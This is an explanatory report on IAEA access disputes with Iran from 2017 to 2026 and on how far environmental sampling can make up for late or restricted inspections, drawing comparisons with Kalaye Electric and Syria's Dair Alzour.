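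Haley told Reuters on August 22 that Iran had a history of "covert actions at military sites, at universities", and asked whether inspectors were checking such places, according to Arab News' *US asks UN nuclear watchdog if Iran military sites to be checked* (2017). The official account of her meeting with Amano the next day was more careful. It referred only to locations where the IAEA "has information regarding activities related to the JCPOA" and did not mention military sites, as The Algemeiner's *Iran Protests to UN Nuclear Agency* noted. This was close to the agency's own position. *Haley Calls for Inspection of Iran's Military Sites after I.A.E.A. Meeting* (Majidyar, 2017) reports that, back in New York, she called for inspections of military and non-military sites alike, without that qualification.

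Iran completely rejected inspections of its military sites. Cone (2017) reported in *Iran rejects U.S. demands for inspectors' access to nuclear sites* that Velayati told the Americans to take their "dream" of such inspections "to the grave". A government spokesman also called them a dream, and Haley replied that in that case Iranian compliance was a dream too.

Amano declined to answer the Iranian statements directly, but he told the Associated Press on August 31 that the IAEA had access to locations "without making distinctions between military and civilian locations", according to The Times of Israel's *UN atomic energy agency*. He repeated the point to the Board on September 11. Velayati responded the next day that the agreements with the IAEA did not mention access to military sites and that Amano had "fabricated" the right, according to a translation by MEMRI, a group that monitors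 Middle Eastern media. Velayati was correct that the access rules do not mention military sites, but they do not mention universities or warehouses either, so his reasoning would exempt those too.

### A pretext, or a right going to waste?

The IAEA agreed with Haley that it could ask to enter a military site, but it saw no reason to do so. An official told Reuters the agency would not visit a place like Parchin "just to send a political signal", according to Daily Sabah's *UN nuclear watchdog sees no need to check Iran military sites* (2017). Officials from the agency and from governments that had signed the deal said a request needed new and credible indications of banned work, and that the United States had supplied none. The IAEA had formally closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work in 2015, so old suspicions about Parchin were not enough.

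Supporters of the deal, such as the Iranian American advocacy group NIAC, argued that the Trump administration wanted Iran to refuse an inspection so that the United States could leave the deal and blame Iran. The timing made this plausible, because Trump had to tell Congress by mid-October whether Iran was complying and had already said he expected to declare that it was not. The United States may well have held back some intelligence to protect its sources. But it named no site and made no specific accusation in public, and the IAEA said it had received nothing new in private.

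A request made on that basis would also have broken the rules of the deal, because the IAEA had to tell Iran the grounds for its concern and paragraph 74 required good faith. Haley's complaint that "numerous undeclared sites" remained uninspected could not serve as grounds, since almost every building in any country is an undeclared site. The Brookings commentary said that even the critics did not want inspectors visiting places such as mess halls in Mashhad at random.

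The opposing argument is that a right to inspect loses its value if nobody uses it. *Ambassador Haley on IAEA Inspections* (Iran Watch, 2017) reproduces a September statement in which Haley called the deal "an empty promise" without inspections and accused unnamed countries of trying to "shield Iran". The IAEA had visited no military site since the deal took effect, while Iranian officials kept saying that it never could. Iran faced no consequences for these statements, and the longer this went on, the more any eventual request would look like a provocation. Section T made the problem worse, because the IAEA needed evidence before it could enter a weapons laboratory, but computer work or a small explosives test might leave none outside the building.

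In September, Amano said that Iran was allowing short-notice visits under the Additional Protocol without trouble and that their number was "quite high". According to Manson (2017), in *U.N. Nuclear Agency Counters Trump Objections to Iran Deal*, he told the Financial Times in November that inspectors had been everywhere they needed to go and that people had "overly exaggerated" the value of visiting military sites. The IAEA was therefore using its access rights, but only at places where Iran did not object in principle.

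The agency was right not to request access to military sites, given the evidence available in 2017. Iran would have had a good excuse to refuse a baseless request. Overcoming that refusal would have required the votes of all five Western members of the Joint Commission, and the Europeans had little reason to support a demand that might destroy the deal. A justified refusal would have damaged the right to inspect more than not using it did.

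The critics' concern still had to be addressed, and Amano's suggestion of a baseline declaration was the most practical way to do it. If Iran listed its high-speed cameras, X-ray machines and similar equipment, inspectors could check them routinely, including on military bases, without accusing Iran of anything. But this needed Iran's consent, and in January 2018 Behrouz Kamalvandi of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization was still insisting that nobody would give the IAEA access to military sites. He said there was "basically no such issue" in the safeguards agreement, the Additional Protocol or the nuclear deal (Majidyar, 2018, *Iran rejects US demand for inspection of military sites*).

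## What happened when inspectors asked for access to undeclared sites after 2018?

In January 2018, agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, took a large archive of nuclear documents from Tehran. Iranian officials were still insisting at the time that nobody would enter their military sites. By August 2019 the IAEA was asking Iran about activities at four places Iran had never declared: Turquzabad, Varamin, "Marivan" and Lavisan-Shian. Iran admitted inspectors to Turquzabad within two months of the first question. It kept them out of Varamin and "Marivan" for seven months after they requested access. Iran had razed Lavisan-Shian in 2003 and 2004, so the agency did not ask to return.

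### From the archive to the first questions

According to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), the IAEA now has the whole archive. The documents describe the AMAD Plan, Iran's suspected weapons program, including its tests at Parchin. The Board had closed its inquiry into that program in December 2015, but the agency's new questions were mainly about uranium. Iran's safeguards agreement covers all its nuclear material, however old, so if Iran had used undeclared uranium in 2003, the agency still needed to know where it was.

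Over the next few years, the IAEA checked the allegations it had received from Israel against commercial satellite images, environmental samples, Iran's earlier reports and, in one case, an answer from another government.

### Turquzabad

The site at Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, was an open-air storage yard for shipping containers. Schiff (2026), in *Reconstructing Iran’s Nuclear Baseline*, says the archive operation led inspectors there. In September 2018, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly accused Iran of keeping nuclear equipment and material at the site.

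By the time inspectors asked about the site, Iran had probably moved much of what was there. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), a report to the Board, satellite images show items leaving between mid-July and mid-August 2018, and scraping and landscaping from early November. The agency asked about the site in January 2019, and Iran replied that it had no undeclared material or activity there. Inspectors took samples in late February.

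Access was fast by the standards of the dispute, but it came half a year after the removals. The samples still contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Their composition suggested uranium conversion, the chemical steps that turn ore into a form suitable for enrichment. Further analysis, which the agency reported to Iran in September 2020, found slightly depleted uranium and low-enriched uranium. The enriched particles contained uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors. They resembled particles inspectors had found in Iran years earlier and traced to imported centrifuge parts.

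The IAEA concluded that the containers had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both. It believed workers had dismantled some containers at the site and removed others intact. Iran said in August 2023 that it had dismantled them all there and would explain where the pieces had gone. Iran had not done so by February 2025, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

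Iran attributes the landscaping to a tenant who leveled the ground at the landlord's request before handing back the property. That is possible, but it does not explain the uranium or the missing containers.

### Seven months of refusal

The IAEA sent Iran questions about Varamin and Marivan in August 2019, with photographs, and received no answer. On January 26 and 27, 2020, it notified Iran under Article 5.c of the Additional Protocol that it wanted to take samples at both places.

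The IAEA's *NPT safeguards agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020) describes the exchange that followed. Iran said on January 27 that it was unable to provide access, but its letter the next day showed that it was unwilling. Iran cited the Board's 2015 resolution and a paragraph of the JCPOA, and wrote that it "will not recognize any allegation on past activities". The agency replied that Iran had not offered another way to settle the agency's questions, which the Protocol required it to do.

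IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi met Salehi in February, and the agency's head of safeguards held talks in Tehran in April and May. On June 2 Iran wrote that it was willing to satisfy the agency but that "legal ambiguities" remained. It asked the agency not to call Iran's position a "denial".

Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA explained the country's objections in *Communication dated 8 June 2020 received from the Permanent Mission* (2020). It argued that the Board had closed the subject in 2015 and that the papers the agency had shown Iran were not authentic. It also invoked a rule of treaty law that an agreement cannot create rights for an outsider. By this reasoning, Israel, which has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, could not use Iran's safeguards agreement against it. But the right to request access belongs to the IAEA, and Israel gained no right by passing on information.

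Iran had a stronger argument about Article 69 of the safeguards agreement, which lets the agency ask for clarification of Iran's reports. Iran said this article could not justify a demand for access, but the agency had based its demand on the Additional Protocol. Iran answered that access under the Protocol should only settle questions about information a state has already provided. This reading would make the Protocol nearly useless for investigating sites a state had not declared.

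Iran's fear of an endless process was more reasonable. It did not want to answer "thousands of pages of fabricated allegations" one by one, and it had made a similar complaint about Parchin in 2012.

Kamalvandi (2020), in *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Request from Islamic Republic of Iran*, added that requests based on Israeli espionage would set an illegitimate precedent. The agency's case rested only partly on the stolen documents. On May 21 it had sent Iran additional evidence from public sources and from information Iran itself had supplied in 2003.

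On June 19, 2020, the Board adopted a resolution calling on Iran to cooperate, over the objections of Russia and China. The Board was responding to Iran's refusal to explain suspected past activities, not to signs of a current weapons program. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Failure to Comply with IAEA Investigation Raises Concerns* described the refusal as troubling but reported no indication that the activities were continuing.

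Iran and the IAEA settled the matter in a joint statement on August 26. Inspectors took samples at Varamin before the end of the month and also visited Marivan under the agreement. Iran has since described this access as voluntary, while the IAEA recorded it as complementary access under the Protocol.

| Place or procedure | First questions | Access request | Sampling | Wait after access request |
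|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | January 2019 | Early 2019 | February 2019 | Less than 2 months |
| Varamin | August 2019 | January 2020 | August 2020 | 7 months |
| Marivan | August 2019 | January 2020 | 2020, after the August 26 agreement | At least 7 months |
| Lavisan-Shian | July 2019 | None | None | Not applicable |
| JCPOA procedure | No deadline | Day 0 | Not guaranteed | 24 days for Iran to resolve the concern |

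The JCPOA procedure would have allowed 24 days to resolve the concern, and Iran took almost nine times as long to agree to access. The five months between the first questions and the access request would not have counted toward the 24 days.

The agency never started that procedure. It told Iran in January 2020 that its requests were "strictly in accordance with" the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, and were unrelated to its monitoring of the JCPOA. It was looking for undeclared nuclear material, which the older agreements already covered.

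The agency probably also had tactical reasons to keep its requests separate from the JCPOA. Iran was using the deal as a defense, and a refusal under the older rules would go to the Board rather than the Joint Commission, where the Western governments were now a vote short.

The choice also let the case outlast the deal. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, but inspectors had already taken their samples, and the agency could keep asking about the results under the safeguards agreement alone.

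### Varamin

The IAEA believes that Varamin was a pilot plant for processing uranium ore between 1999 and 2003. Iran allegedly milled the ore there, converted it into uranium oxide, and produced uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, on a laboratory scale. In 2004 Iran demolished most of the buildings, and the agency considered the scraping and landscaping consistent with sanitizing the site.

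Sixteen years later, inspectors still found uranium particles consistent with conversion. The agency told Iran about them in January 2021 and received no answer for more than a year. In March 2022 Iran said the site had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until 2004. The agency replied that neither the satellite images from those years nor the samples supported this. Iran then suggested that a third party had contaminated the site to incriminate Iran, but provided no evidence.

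The agency also had indications that containers from Varamin ended up at Turquzabad. Albright and colleagues describe the IAEA's later reconstruction, in which staff closing the plant sorted equipment and material by how contaminated and how useful they were, packed them into 13 containers, and marked five as "essential". The sorting suggests that Iran wanted to keep the equipment rather than just get rid of an old plant.

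The IAEA found, however, that the work at Varamin would not have produced the enriched and depleted uranium particles detected at Turquzabad. Iran dismissed the satellite evidence for the transfer as one poor-quality image and said the changes at Varamin had involved only one building.

### Marivan

The IAEA had already identified "Marivan", a site near the town of Abadeh, as the location of the hemispherical explosives test. The site had an outdoor test area with two bunkers and, separately, a group of support buildings. The agency suspected that Iran had tested explosives there in 2003 and had prepared to use neutron detectors, which would make sense if Iran planned a later test with nuclear material.

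Demolition of the support buildings at Marivan began in July 2019, immediately after the IAEA told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad. By the agency's own dates, it first asked about Marivan that August and first requested access in January 2020, although Albright and colleagues attribute the demolition to an access request in 2019. The agency's timeline is more suspicious, because whoever ordered the demolition may have guessed which site the agency would ask about next.

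The samples contained processed uranium, including depleted uranium. After the inspectors left, the bunkers disappeared as well. Albright and colleagues report that the inspectors had been unable to enter the control bunker, so they lost the chance to examine it.

Iran's explanations changed over time. In August 2021 it said that nobody had used the support buildings between 1994 and 2018, but satellite images contradicted this. It also said that the buildings had belonged to a mine run by an organization from another country. When the IAEA asked that country's government about this, it replied that nothing in Iran's account linked the mining work to the particles. In 2022 Iran said that a private buyer had demolished the buildings in 2019 to recover metal. By 2025 it was blaming scavengers instead.

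Iran said that a bomb disposal unit had used the bunkers as shelters, that unknown people had looted them after the inspection, and that Iran had then demolished them. It called the agency's photographs of the bunkers fabricated, although the photographs matched the satellite images and what inspectors had seen.

In 2023 Iran offered a possible explanation for the depleted uranium. The IAEA then said the Marivan matter was "no longer outstanding at that stage", but it did not withdraw its assessment of the explosives work.

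### The uranium disc from Lavisan-Shian

Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran, was an early headquarters of the weapons program. In 2019 the IAEA had indications that in 2002 or 2003 someone in Iran had drilled into a disc of natural uranium metal and chemically processed the shavings. In July 2019 it asked Iran where the disc had come from and where it was, but Iran did not reply. The agency did not know at first where the work had taken place, but in May 2020 it named Lavisan-Shian to Iran as the location.

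The agency had visited the site in 2004 and found it cleared. It saw no value in returning, so it looked for the disc instead. Iran had produced similar discs at the Jaber Ibn Hayan Multipurpose Laboratory, a declared facility in Tehran. Inspectors searched the laboratory's stocks in September 2020 and November 2021. They did not find the disc but could not rule out that Iran had melted it down and mixed it with declared metal.

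In January 2022 the IAEA told Iran that it considered the matter no longer outstanding. It had concluded that Iran had drilled at least one of ten such discs, weighing about 10 kilograms in total, and had not declared the work. The agency later explained that further efforts were "unlikely to prove fruitful" because Iran was providing no information, the site was gone and too much time had passed. Closing the matter without an explanation from Iran gives other states a bad incentive, since Iran had caused two of the three obstacles.

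In March 2022 the IAEA measured laboratory waste and metal that Iran was dissolving at another plant, and the amount of uranium did not match Iran's declaration. Iran corrected its records in February 2024, which removed the discrepancy at that plant but revealed one at the laboratory, because the waste had contained less uranium than Iran had declared 20 years earlier. The IAEA concluded that some uranium from metal-making experiments between 1995 and 2000 was unaccounted for, and that measurement error could not explain the gap. In 2014 the agency had attributed an earlier discrepancy at the laboratory to normal uncertainty. Iran rejected the new calculation.

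### The comprehensive report of May 2025

In March 2022 Grossi and Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, agreed on a timetable for settling the remaining questions, much like the 2015 road-map. Iran sent documents, the agency sent further questions, and officials met three times. They kept to the timetable, but unlike in 2015, the file stayed open. Grossi reported in May 2022 that Iran had mostly repeated old information and that the particles at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan remained unexplained.

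A second joint statement, in March 2023, produced limited progress. That September, Iran barred several experienced inspectors. The safeguards agreement allows this, but it made the agency's work harder. In November 2024, the Board asked Grossi for a full assessment of past and present undeclared material in Iran.

The IAEA's resulting report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), connected the four sites for the first time. The agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of "an undeclared structured nuclear program" that lasted until the early 2000s. According to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025), Iran stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from the program at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018.

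The IAEA also found that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and related activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It excluded Marivan from this finding because it had evidence only that Iran had planned to use nuclear material there.

According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA assessed that Iran used the uranium from Lavisan-Shian in explosively driven neutron sources, which it built into scaled-down implosion devices and detonated. The agency counted four tests of full-scale hemispherical explosive systems at Marivan. It believed Iran was preparing a "cold test" there, which uses a complete bomb design with natural or depleted uranium in place of the weapons-grade core, but did not know whether Iran had carried one out.

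These findings went further than the feasibility studies the IAEA had described in 2015. But they concerned work from more than 20 years earlier, and the agency found no credible indications of a similar program in 2025. It could not tell whether Iran had used up the missing uranium, mixed it with declared material or kept it outside safeguards.

The agency also reported conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents. According to Albright and colleagues, these included questions that inspectors intended to ask. Iran could use such questions to prepare its answers, and perhaps the site, before an inspection.

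### The vote on non-compliance

On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. According to Rauf, 19 of the Board's 35 members voted in favor, three voted against and 11 abstained. The other two did not vote. The Board had already passed five resolutions on Iran's cooperation since 2020, but it had not found Iran in non-compliance since 2005.

The IAEA's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), defines the breach as Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time over undeclared material and activities. The Board found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons, though it did not find that Iran was building a bomb. This finding allowed the Board to report Iran to the Security Council, but it left the decision on when to do so for later. Albright and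 colleagues had urged an immediate referral.

The Board again demanded that Iran explain the particles at Varamin and Turquzabad, say where the material or contaminated equipment was, and give the agency any access it needed. Israel began bombing Iran within hours, according to *A New Baseline to Prevent a Nuclear Iran* (Ruhe, 2026).

### Iran's rebuttal

Iran had answered the report nine days before the vote, in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It denied having any undeclared nuclear material and said the assessment rested on documents that Israel had forged. It also argued that the Board had closed all questions about the past in 2015, and that the agency had reopened questions about two sites it no longer considered outstanding.

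Iran also complained that the IAEA had published new allegations, including those about neutron sources and hexafluoride cylinders, without discussing them with Iran first. If that is true, the criticism is fair, because a state should be able to answer specific claims before its accuser publishes them. The complaint matters less for the older questions about Varamin and Marivan, which Iran had left unanswered for years.

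Iran's main explanation for the uranium was sabotage. It said that its security services had found new clues and that it had shown traces of sabotage to the agency's head of safeguards on May 28, 2025. Agents who could remove an archive from Tehran could perhaps also scatter uranium dust, but they would have had to contaminate three sites with several kinds of uranium. Sabotage also would not explain the containers seen leaving Turquzabad in the images, or Iran's differing accounts of the demolition at Marivan.

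Iran had stronger evidence for its claim about how many inspections it accepted. In 2024 the IAEA carried out 493 inspections in Iran, out of 682 in the 32 states with safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force. Those figures show extensive access to declared material, but they can't show that Iran's declaration was complete.

### The inquiry in late 2026

The IAEA has not announced that the questions about Varamin and Turquzabad are resolved. Ruhe wrote in July 2026 that the strikes on Iran had not clarified the concerns about undeclared sites. The agency could not even check declared facilities. According to The Jerusalem Post, Grossi told the Board in September that Iran had given the agency neither information about those facilities nor access to them.

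By November 2026 the Board was arguing mainly about newer problems. Iran had still not admitted inspectors to the sites bombed in June 2025, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The agency was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but not opened, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran said talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat, as the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported. Inspectors had not verified about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent since the 2025 strikes, which made the 10 kilograms of natural uranium metal from the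 old program a much less urgent question.

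## How far can environmental sampling make up for late or restricted access?

In 2020 inspectors found uranium particles at Varamin, 16 years after Iran had demolished most of the plant. At Lavisan-Shian in 2004, they found none soon after Iran had demolished the site, although the IAEA later concluded that Iran had handled undeclared uranium metal there. So whether environmental sampling works doesn't depend only on the length of the delay. It works best where people processed a lot of uranium and inspectors can choose what to wipe. It can't detect weapons work that involved no nuclear material, however early inspectors arrive.

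### From dust to a measurement

Environmental sampling works because, according to the European Union's Joint Research Centre, every process releases a little of its material, however leak-tight the equipment. If uranium hexafluoride gas escapes through a valve or pipe joint in an enrichment plant, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms solid particles. Machining uranium metal also makes dust. Many of the particles are about a micrometer across, too small to see. They drift before they settle, and people then spread them on shoes, tools and clothes. Cleaners can easily miss particles in cracks, in drains or on top of pipes.

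Inspectors collect the dust on cotton squares 10 centimeters wide. The particles' radioactivity is too weak to detect, so the squares are easy to ship, but inspectors can't find the particles on the spot with a radiation meter. The IAEA developed the method in Iraq in the 1990s, when inspectors wiped items from a bombed nuclear facility with cotton towels and found uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched.

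The IAEA's clean laboratory near Vienna analyzes about 400 samples a year. The agency reports that the laboratory's instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. A uranium oxide particle one micrometer across weighs about five trillionths of a gram, so a single particle can be enough for detection.

Laboratories usually analyze samples in two ways at once, according to the IAEA. Bulk analysis measures all the uranium on a swipe together, while particle analysis measures grains one at a time. If a swipe held 999 particles of natural uranium and one of the same size enriched to 90 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, bulk analysis would give an average of about 0.8 percent, barely above the natural level of 0.7 percent. Particle analysis could detect the enriched particle.

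The laboratory first has to find that grain. Technicians move the dust from the swipe onto a small disc and place it in a large-geometry secondary ion mass spectrometer (LG-SIMS). An ion beam scans the disc for uranium and gives a rough estimate of each particle's enrichment. *The Benefits of LG-SIMS Automated Particle Measurement (APM) Screening Data* describes this screening step. Operators then aim the beam at the most interesting particles. It knocks charged atoms off the surface, and a magnet bends the paths of lighter atoms more than those of heavier ones, so detectors can count each isotope separately.

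Some laboratories use an older technique instead. They expose the particles to neutrons, which split some of the uranium-235, and the fragments leave tracks in a film that show where the particles are. Technicians then heat each particle until it gives off ions they can measure. Both techniques are expensive and slow, according to *Single Particle Uranium Analysis*, a February 2026 workshop abstract.

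The measurements can also go wrong when two particles lie close together, because the beam may hit both and produce an average that matches neither, suggesting an enrichment level that nobody made. Tomita, Tomita and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate automatic analysis of individual uranium particles*, tested this on samples of known composition. Such mixing made 22.5 percent of results inaccurate with the usual manual method and 57.5 percent with the usual automatic one. They then had an operator pick out individual particles under an electron microscope before the automatic analysis. They measured 40 particles overnight this way, and every result agreed with the known value.

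### Natural, depleted and enriched uranium

Enriched uranium particles are the easiest to interpret because they do not occur in nature. Someone must have enriched the uranium, though not necessarily in the building where inspectors found it, since equipment can carry particles from one country to another.

Depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium, is left over from enrichment. It has ordinary uses, including radiation shielding and ammunition. In 2003 inspectors found undeclared depleted uranium at two facilities in Tehran. Iran suggested that it came from imported shielded containers. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) reports that the agency compared the particles with samples from the countries concerned and concluded that this was possible.

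The same summer, inspectors found depleted uranium at another Tehran laboratory in the form of uranium tetrafluoride, a compound made as a step toward uranium hexafluoride. A shipping container would not explain that compound. Iran then admitted to past conversion experiments that it had not reported. Inspectors needed the chemical form and the comparison samples to tell the innocent case from the suspicious one, because the isotopes alone were not enough.

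Natural uranium is the hardest to interpret because all soil contains it. Analysts have to look at a particle's shape and chemistry for signs that someone processed it. Even if they find such signs, the particle could have come from an ore-processing plant, a reactor fuel plant or a weapons laboratory.

### How long the answer takes

A swipe takes "days or weeks" to analyze, according to an article that Georgia Tech republished. GlobalSpec's *Microextraction probe speeds safeguards analysis* puts the chemical separation in conventional analysis alone at about 30 days. In disputed cases the wait has been longer:

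| Place | Sampling | IAEA gives or discusses results | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric, Iran | August 9–12, 2003 | September 16, 2003 | 5 weeks |
| Dair Alzour, Syria | June 23, 2008 | October 22, 2008 | 4 months |
| Three related sites, Syria | June and October 2024 | June 4, 2025 | 8 to 11 months |

These intervals include diplomacy as well as laboratory work, but each is longer than the 24-day procedure in the nuclear deal. If inspectors must also wait for the results before they look around, as a strict reading of the Additional Protocol requires, the state has another four months to alter the building during a four-month analysis.

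Faster methods of analysis shorten the wait for results, but they can't recover what a state removed before anyone took a sample. Automated screening combined with quick shipping can provide a first indication that a plant has exceeded its declared enrichment limit, which a laboratory then confirms. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States has developed a pen-sized probe that takes material straight from the swipe, without the slow chemical steps. Its researchers have also tried a faster way of measuring single particles, according to Spectroscopy (2025).

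### Kalaye Electric

Iran made centrifuge parts at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran. In February 2003 it acknowledged this but said it had never tested the parts with nuclear material, there or anywhere else. Inspectors visited in March, but Iran refused to let them take samples. It refused again in July, before agreeing to a visit from August 9 to 12.

By then, workers had changed the premises considerably. Iran said it was turning a storage building into a laboratory. The IAEA warned that the changes might affect the accuracy of the samples and its ability to check what Iran had done there.

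The samples nevertheless contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. On October 21, Iran admitted to testing centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium hexafluoride. According to the IAEA's November 2003 report, the gas came from two imported cylinders. Inspectors had earlier found 1.9 kilograms missing from these cylinders, and Iran had blamed leaking valves and summer heat. Iranian authorities had invented the leak to conceal the tests.

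Supporters of sampling often cite Kalaye, with good reason, because the method worked there even after months of Iranian refusal and a renovation of the site. But Iran also faced pressure from an earlier judgment by the agency's centrifuge experts that it could not have developed the machines at its Natanz plant without testing them with gas.

Iran said that the highly enriched uranium particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts and that it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 percent. Inspectors later traced particles found in Iran to such parts. The sampling helped expose a false statement about gas tests, but it did not show that Iran had made uranium anywhere near weapons grade.

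### Lavisan-Shian

Iran renovated Kalaye but razed Lavisan-Shian. Reuters reported that satellite photos showed the demolition took place between August 2003 and May 2004. Iran described the site as a former military research laboratory with no link to nuclear work. The United States accused Iran of removing a substantial amount of topsoil. Inspectors took soil samples, and a diplomat in Vienna said they had "come back negative so far".

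With no building left, inspectors had no walls, drains or ventilation ducts to wipe. They had to rely on soil, and some of the original soil may have been gone.

If the IAEA was right to conclude later that Iran had processed uranium metal there, the negative result from the 2004 soil samples was accurate but misleading about the laboratory that had stood on the site. The later conclusion relies on other information, so the case does not prove that the cleanup caused the negative result. There may have been little uranium outdoors in the first place, and in either case inspectors could not have detected the work from these samples.

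### Dair Alzour

Syria is the most useful comparison for Iran because a change of government there eventually let inspectors find out how good their earlier evidence had been.

On September 6, 2007, Israel bombed a large building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The IAEA learned only in April 2008 of the allegation that the building was an unfinished nuclear reactor. Its first report on the case, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008), records that Syria had cleared and leveled the ground by late October 2007. On May 2, 2008, the agency asked to visit Dair Alzour and three other places that member states believed were connected to it. Syria allowed one visit to the bombed site, on June 23, with access to all the remaining buildings, but refused access to the other three places.

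The samples contained a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Inspectors had little reason to expect uranium because, according to the allegation, the reactor had never operated or held nuclear material.

Syria pointed out that one sample contained three uranium particles, while four others taken within 30 meters of it contained none. It argued that the uranium must have come from Israel's missiles. Israel replied that it "could not have been the source" but offered no details. After further analysis, the IAEA (2009) considered Syria's explanation unlikely, because the isotopes, chemistry and shape of the particles did not match those of uranium munitions. To test the explanation properly, the agency needed to sample the debris and salvaged equipment, but Syria would not show it where they were.

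The particles also had limits as evidence. According to the Arms Control Association, a senior UN official called them "extremely small", and their size made it harder to determine their composition and purpose. The samples also contained graphite, which reactors of the alleged type use to slow neutrons, but the grains were too small for the laboratory to test whether the graphite was pure enough for that use. The stainless steel was suitable for both nuclear and non-nuclear uses.

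The IAEA (2011) therefore relied mainly on other evidence when it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Images showed the building's layout, and the pumps at the site could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor. The particles supported this conclusion but could not have established it. The agency had no such evidence about the other three places and did not assess them.

The IAEA waited 16 years to take samples at three places in Syria. Its 2025 report says that inspectors visited two of them in June 2024, while Bashar al-Assad was still in power, and the third in October. They found many particles of processed natural uranium at one of the three places. Some of the particles were consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide.

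Syria's new government, which took power at the end of 2024, allowed a second round of sampling in June 2025. In July 2026 it told the IAEA about a site the agency had not known of. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach the uranium inside. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Fuel rods made up 55 tonnes, and the rest was scrap and waste, according to *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026).

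The IAEA now says Syria was building a reactor. Excavation has uncovered the cooling system, and the agency has confirmed that the three other sites were connected to the project. One was for conversion or fuel fabrication, and the other two stored construction material, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Syria also planned to separate plutonium from spent fuel at one of the storage sites. QNA's *IAEA Board Ends Syria's "Non-Compliance" Case* reports that the Board voted unanimously on September 9, 2026 to close the case.

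The suspicion raised by the particles from 2008 proved correct, but nobody could have used them to estimate that Syria had 73 tonnes of uranium or to find where it was. Sampling kept the agency's questions open until a government was willing to answer them. Murphy (2026) reports in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* that Grossi told the Board the agency had resolved its questions after receiving "the necessary access and information".

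### The argument over 24 days

When Congress reviewed the nuclear deal in 2015, officials and experts disagreed about whether Iran could clean a site in 24 days. Obama and Moniz, a nuclear physicist who had helped negotiate the deal, argued that nuclear material leaves lasting traces. Rauf agreed, writing that no state could "confidently" erase every sign of nuclear material from a place where it had used some. Heinonen and Albright replied that Iran could clean a small site within the 24 days.

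Moniz was mostly talking about a different kind of site from Heinonen and Albright. His argument is strong for an enrichment plant with thousands of centrifuges and kilometers of pipes. In DW's *Can inspectors return to Iran's nuclear sites?* (2026), the radiochemist Georg Steinhauser likewise said that such plants are large and inevitably leave traces. Heinonen and Albright were concerned about a room where a few people might machine a uranium part or test a small device.

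An example with invented numbers clarifies the disagreement. Suppose a site contains 10,000 uranium particles before cleaning, and inspectors have a 5 percent chance of collecting each one that remains afterward. The chance of missing them all is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of remaining particles.

| Particles removed | Particles left | Chance of collecting at least one | Chance of collecting at least three |
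|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 99% | 88% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 5% | 0% |

Removing 99 percent of the particles barely helps the state escape detection, but removing 99.9 percent gives it a better than even chance. The last column matters because one particle may not be conclusive. The IAEA thought the two particles from Parchin were too few to show a connection with nuclear material. If inspectors need at least three, they will probably succeed after 99 percent removal but almost certainly fail after 99.9 percent.

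The chance of detection depends as much on how many particles were there to begin with as on how thoroughly the site was cleaned. If a small experiment left only 100 particles, removing 99 percent of them would leave one, and inspectors would have a 5 percent chance of collecting it. Heinonen and Albright could therefore be right about such an experiment even if Moniz was right about the plant.

Delay mainly affects how many particles are left, while restrictions on access affect the chance of collecting each one. Suppose inspectors can wipe only surfaces that the state has approved, and the chance of collecting each particle falls from 5 percent to 1 percent. With 100 particles left, their chance of collecting at least one drops from 99 percent to 63 percent. Good access can make up for a lot of cleaning. If inspectors can move around freely and open up drains and ducts, and the chance per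 particle rises to 20 percent, they have an 89 percent chance of collecting at least one even when only 10 particles are left.

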